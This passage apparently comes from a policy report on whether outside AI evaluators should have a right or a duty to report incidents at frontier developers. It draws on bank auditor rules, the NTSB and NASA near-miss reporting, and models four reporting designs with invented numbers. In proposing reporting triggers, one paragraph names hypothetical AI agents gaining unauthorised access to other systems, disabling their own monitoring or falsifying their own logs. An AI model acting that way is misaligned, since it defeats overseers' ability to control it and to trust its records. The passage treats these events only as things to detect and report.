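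The modern rules, made under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, cover auditors of banks, insurers and many other financial firms. An auditor must tell the regulator if it reasonably believes that the firm may have broken a regulatory requirement and that this could be of material significance to the regulator. It must also do so if it believes that the firm may be unable to stay in business. Reporting in good faith does not breach any duty to the client. An auditor that resigns or is dismissed must tell the regulator whether anything about the departure needs the regulator's attention.

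These rules are broader than Section 10A because the auditor doesn't have to wait for the board to fail to act. They also cover information that an auditor may share but has no duty to report. An AI evaluator with the same protection could call a regulator about a worrying pattern in a developer's logs before it was sure an incident had happened.

The duty did not ensure that auditors and regulators talked to each other. In 2011 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee said that bank auditors and regulators had rarely met as the financial crisis approached, and called this a dereliction of duty by both.

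A British bank needs a licence, and the regulator its auditor reports to already supervises the bank, understands its business and can restrict what it does. The main difference for frontier AI is that Britain has no such regulator, so an evaluator with the same duty would first need someone to report to.

### Air-accident investigation

One critic of METR's work at OpenAI proposed the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a model. Airlines must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately, and the NTSB can inspect wreckage and demand records without the company's agreement. The airline and the manufacturer provide technical experts for the investigation, but the NTSB writes the report and decides when to publish it.

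Accident investigators in most countries work to find causes and leave blame to the courts. US law supports this by barring the use of the NTSB's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to obstruct an investigation. In the incentive model, this reduces *C* without hiding anything from the public.

An investigation board for AI, like the NTSB for aviation, would have solved many of the problems with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI would not have chosen the investigators, the questions or the dates, and METR would not have had to worry about being invited back. But the NTSB rarely has to find out whether an accident took place, because people usually notice a plane crash. An incident inside an AI developer may leave no trace outside the company's logs, so the board would be most useful for incidents that were already known.

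Aviation has a separate system for less visible problems. NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removes the names before publishing anything. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, which gives pilots a personal reason to report. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, far more than auditors have ever made under Section 10A. A similar scheme for AI would suit a developer's engineers better than outside evaluators, who usually have no violation of their own to report.

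Aviation also shows how companies can put pressure on people who check safety from the inside. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees certify parts of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey in which 39% of these employees felt undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Embedded AI evaluators don't work for the company they evaluate, which should help, but they depend on it for workspace, data and future invitations.

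### Four designs for reporting

Legislators could give evaluators a duty to report or only a right to, and the reports could go to the public or confidentially to a regulator. Legislators could also require a public notice whenever a developer withdraws an evaluator's access. The table applies the incentive model to four such designs. As before, access is worth 10 and a review has a 20% chance of finding something reportable. All the numbers are invented.

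| Design | Chance of a report (*r*) | Cost of a report (*C*) | Expected cost (*qrC*) | Does voluntary access last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to report publicly, which evaluators use 40% of the time | 0.4 | 100 | 8 | Yes |
| Duty to report publicly | 1 | 100 | 20 | No |
| Duty to report to a regulator in confidence | 1 | 40 | 8 | Yes |
| Duty to report publicly, plus public notice of withdrawn access | 1 | 100 | 20 | Yes, if the notice would cost the developer more than 10 |

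A right to report is the easiest option to introduce. A law could void any contract term that stops an evaluator from telling an authority about an incident, much as existing laws do for some employees. Developers could also grant the right themselves. Brundage and colleagues want them to promise not to retaliate against good-faith researchers, and point out that they can do so before any law requires it. But each report would still be the evaluator's choice, so a developer could hold it against the evaluator, and METR's worry about future invitations would remain. Britain's experience with bank auditors also suggests that permission may not be enough.

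A duty to report would let an evaluator tell the developer that it had no choice but to report. If the duty applies to every evaluator, a developer gains less by switching to one that reports less. But a duty could lead developers to stop granting access voluntarily, as the model shows. It could also lead evaluators to report trivial events to protect themselves, or to avoid looking closely at anything they might have to report. Small organisations might refuse the riskiest work for fear of lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour that would protect auditors from liability if they follow good practice, though they warn against leaving nobody liable when harm results.

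A duty to report also needs a clear trigger, which is harder to define for AI than for financial accounts. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement about the key risks of AI systems and how they might arise. The duty would miss many incidents if it covered only illegal acts, and nearly all of them if it covered only catastrophic risks. A list of specific events would be easier to apply. It could include an agent gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, disabling its own monitoring or falsifying its own logs.

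Confidential reports to a regulator cost the developer less, because customers, competitors and journalists do not see them. In the invented case, a full duty becomes compatible with voluntary access once the cost of a report falls below 50. Confidential reports would also give the regulator the second list it needs to estimate what is missing. But the public has to trust the regulator to act. The SEC told GAO that it investigates every Section 10A report, but no agency that now receives AI incident reports has shown comparable capacity. An agency that wanted good relations with developers could also ignore a report. Regularly publishing anonymous summaries, with the number of reports received and acted on, would make this harder to hide.

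American company law already has a model for requiring public notice when a company withdraws an evaluator's access. In 2003, according to GAO, a listed company had five business days to disclose that its auditor had resigned, been dismissed or declined to stand for reappointment. It also had to describe certain disagreements with the auditor and disclose whether the auditor had needed to widen the audit significantly but had not done so. An equivalent rule for AI would stop companies from leaving evaluations without public notice, which METR's pilot allowed. The notice would not have to reveal anything about a model, and the requirement would give the companies with the most to hide a stronger reason to stay.

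The SEC received about 2,800 of these notices in the 2002 financial year, and most cannot have involved a scandal. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could follow up every notice about AI. A bigger weakness is that a developer could keep its evaluator but show it less, or never invite one. Notices would therefore have to cover significant cuts in access too. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do, with arbitration if the company disagrees. An evaluator refused the logs for May without a good reason would then have to treat that month as a possible problem in its conclusions.

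Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors give their full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. An oversight body could inspect auditors' work and revoke their credentials. None of the paper's eight recommendations is a duty to report incidents, but a regulator that received a full report would learn of any incident in it. Several co-authors work at METR or Apollo Research, which would gain work if auditing expanded but would also be subject to the proposed inspections and penalties.

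The most promising combination follows the order of events in Section 10A. An evaluator that found an incident on an agreed list would tell the developer, which would have a few days to report it to a regulator in confidence and send the evaluator proof. If no proof arrived, the evaluator would have to report the incident itself, with protection from lawsuits. If the developer then ended or reduced the evaluator's access, it would have to announce this. The developer would keep some control over how the regulator first learned of the incident, and the evaluator would rarely have to report to the regulator itself. A developer and an evaluator could write most of this into their next contract, since California already accepts incident reports from the public.
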